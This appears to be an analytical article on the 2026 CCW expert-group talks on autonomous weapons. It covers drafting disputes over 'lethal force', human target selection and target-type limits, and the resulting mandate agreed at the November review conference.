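If the word "lethal" in the CCW's mandate limited the text to weapons that kill people, the group would in effect have adopted something close to the persons-only scope before it discussed control. The December draft prevented this with a separate clause, under which a weapon still counts if it can be used without loss of life, "such as to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury".

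On 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's last session, Robert in den Bosch suggested that the characterisation refer to engaging a target "with lethal force". An automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers the argument that followed the next morning.

Greece called lethality a crucial element, and Israel thought the phrase reflected the proper focus of the text. Japan also supported the phrase, but reasoned that it would not limit the text to weapons that cause loss of life as long as the clause on objects stayed. Germany accepted the phrase on condition that the clause stayed.

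Belgium wanted the phrase removed because, its delegate said, it could exclude weapons with no inherently lethal capability, such as cyber weapons. The delegate added that accepting "lethal" in the name had already been a major concession. Denmark pointed out that IHL rules on means and methods of warfare contain no criterion of lethality. Norway, Canada and Belgium could accept a Swiss compromise, "with force".

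Japan's reading is sound for most weapons that armies use against objects. A missile that destroys an unstaffed radar carries a warhead that would kill anyone beside it, so it uses lethal force against the radar even if nobody dies. The phrase "lethal force" would matter more for a weapon that disables a generator through its software. The larger risk was that a government might later read the phrase as force against people, and only the clause on objects prevented that reading.

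On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, "including the manner of engagement", and that the clause on effects is part of it. He said the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

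This goes against the German army's 2019 paper, which relied on a weapon's intended use. Phalanx and Iron Dome would therefore seem to fall within the characterisation. A government that wants to exempt them could instead seek an exclusion, because the December draft left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future.

### When a person has already chosen the target

A second dispute concerned weapons whose target a person has picked. The drafts of 2026 excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". This exclusion applies to both people and objects, so it covers a drone whose pilot has marked a soldier and a shell that gunners fire at a tank formation they have seen.

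Norway understood a "specific group" as one whose members are together in space and time, such as a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not count, even if a commander had named each of them, and neither would enemy vehicles in general. In den Bosch took a similar view in his statement on the last day. The attackers must themselves have determined the group, for example a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the machine finds its members, the weapon is still covered.

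The harder question was whether choosing the target is enough for the exclusion to apply. In den Bosch had suggested that the people concerned should also determine "the moment of engagement". Suppose the weapon in the earlier example, which circles until a radar beside a market transmits, can attack only that one radar. If choosing the target is enough, the text does not cover the weapon, and none of the limits on how long it may search apply. If the commander must also have determined the moment, the text does cover it, because she does not know when the radar will transmit.

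Israel opposed the addition because, in its view, a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China objected that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War and that nobody can know in advance when such a weapon will act, so the addition would bring in many weapons that China does not regard as autonomous. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States proposed "timing of attack". Singapore preferred that attackers take "the anticipated circumstances" into account, since nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy will do.

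Singapore is right that no commander determines the circumstances of a strike, but its wording, unlike Israel's, would still require her to consider the market.

### The limit on types of target

All the drafts of 2025 and 2026 omitted the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. During the September 2025 session, Stop Killer Robots complained that the ban was one of the crucial elements still missing, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. Even so, 42 states declared at that session that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, without making the ban a condition. Human Rights Watch later took the same position.

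For a time, the drafts also contained the other half of the two-tier scope, a limit on the objects that autonomous weapons may attack. The table tracks both halves.

| Text | Weapons that target people | Limit on objects |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC recommendation, May 2021 | Banned | For example, only military objectives by nature |
| Draft of 12 May 2025 | No ban | Only military objectives by nature, according to the ICRC |
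| Draft of 18 December 2025 | No ban | Only "military objects" |
| Draft of 7 July 2026 | No ban | None of this kind |

The ICRC cites both 2025 drafts as examples of a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the December wording is looser. Under it, states were to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects", a term that IHL does not define. It could mean things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, which is evidently how the ICRC understood it. But it could also mean any object that is a lawful target at the time, including a bus carrying troops, in which case the clause would add nothing to the rule of distinction.

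A soldier is not an object on either reading. A government that followed the December clause exactly would therefore have used autonomous weapons only against objects, and would have needed no separate ban on targeting people. But the clause was weak because it was one of several measures that states "should" take. The ICRC asked for both the clause and the ban.

The December draft also contained a broader measure, under which states would limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The measure does not specify any type of target, so a commander could comply by restricting a weapon to soldiers.

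The only targets the December draft prohibited were civilians and civilian objects, which IHL already protects. It mentioned combatants once, in a paragraph based on the Martens Clause.

The July 2026 draft no longer included the limit to military objects. The ICRC wanted the limit restored because objects that are military by nature seldom return to civilian use. It did not name the governments that had wanted it removed. It said that the lack of a ban on targeting people and the removal of the limit "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of the text, but it still called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

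### The last week of the expert group

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It received a revised draft from in den Bosch on the Thursday, and another United Nations transcript records his explanation of the changes. The largest was the deletion of a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" would have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

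Switzerland's delegate said that his government would judge the text partly by whether it kept "the essential logic of the two-tier approach". He meant that the text should clearly prohibit some systems and effectively regulate others. This differs from the two-tier scope, because a text can do both without distinguishing people from objects. The American delegate accepted this test and thought that the draft did well on it. His main concern was that the text should state legal principles accurately and not present anything else as law.

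The ICRC's 2021 recommendation also had two tiers, but it put weapons that target people in the upper tier, which is banned. The group's drafts ban a weapon only if it is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering, has effects that its users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. An automatic sentry gun on a fenced strip would therefore not be banned just for targeting people.

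The group finished during the night. In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock" on Friday evening, which is presumably why he dates the adoption to 4 September, while Reuters and Human Rights Watch date it to the 5th. His summary of the adopted report appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. He said the report characterises the weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, with details of how people should exercise both.

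Human Rights Watch called the adopted report "significantly watered down". It credited the group with the characterisation and with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it said that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and it listed the losses:

- references to the design and development of the weapons;
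- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- coverage of all international law, which the report narrows to IHL.

Only weeks earlier, the ICRC had described predictability and the other requirements as essential. It saw them as helping to give practical effect to the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, the successor to the first of the two bans it proposed in 2021. Some delegations objected that IHL does not recognise the terms, so on the Thursday In den Bosch had tried to save the requirements by adding explanations of them.

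Two of the other cuts particularly affect attacks on people. A text that covers only IHL leaves out human rights law, which governs the police, so the report has little bearing on a police force's use of an autonomous weapon against a crowd. The other cut removed references to ethics that had supported the argument from dignity. Under the December draft, commanders were to assess the effects of a weapon's choices with "due regard for ethical considerations".

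Neither Human Rights Watch's summary nor in den Bosch's mentions a ban on weapons that target people or a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and the group is very unlikely to have restored either in its last hours. Most of the late changes that Human Rights Watch describes weakened the text. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had diluted three years of work "in the last hours" (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, The Straits Times).

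### What the governments thought they had agreed

On its face, the adopted report's requirement of control and human judgement is close to the all-targets scope. It applies to every weapon within the characterisation, which can include weapons that only destroy objects. The text does not include the persons-only scope.

Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record on the last day that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon could act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, for instance to protect itself. It also said that the word "must" in the text reflects obligations each state already has, and that the group's work should not become a step towards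 a binding instrument.

On this interpretation, the commander who launches the radar weapon beside the market has only her existing duties. This is the fourth answer on scope, that the law needs no new requirement, put in the language of human control. Other governments that joined the consensus believe the same words are the start of a new rule. At the preparatory meeting, Austria said that humans must always remain in control and that the agreed text should be the basis for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. It warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

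Russia agreed that human control is important for complying with IHL, but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. According to Reuters, Russia and the United States both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and Washington had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Britain stressed IHL and military expertise, and wanted a new mandate that would preserve the consensus. China supported developing rules within the CCW, but did not say which rules.

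None of these statements depended on whether the target is a person. The main dispute in September was about legal force, and governments that agreed on legal force could disagree about targets. Belgium and Denmark wanted a characterisation that clearly covered weapons aimed at objects, but neither asked for a ban on weapons aimed at people in the debate on paragraph 25.

### The First Committee and the review conference

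Support for negotiations grew in 2026. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The ICRC reported that 163 states supported it. At the same stage in 2025, 156 states had voted for a more cautious resolution. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the earlier resolution asked the CCW parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

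A committee vote cannot bind the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision. Before the review conference opened in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

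The conference agreed on a two-year mandate for the experts early on Saturday 21 November. Its Swiss president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol, but the parties are not committed to adopting one.

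News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for the two bans and the restrictions it proposed in 2021.

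The president described the experts' task differently, saying they would clarify which weapons "can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" (IHL) and which states can only regulate. If the experts keep to that division, supporters of a ban on weapons that target people will have to defend it mainly on IHL grounds. They would need to persuade governments such as Russia that no sensor can reliably tell when a soldier is surrendering, and arguments about dignity would help them little.
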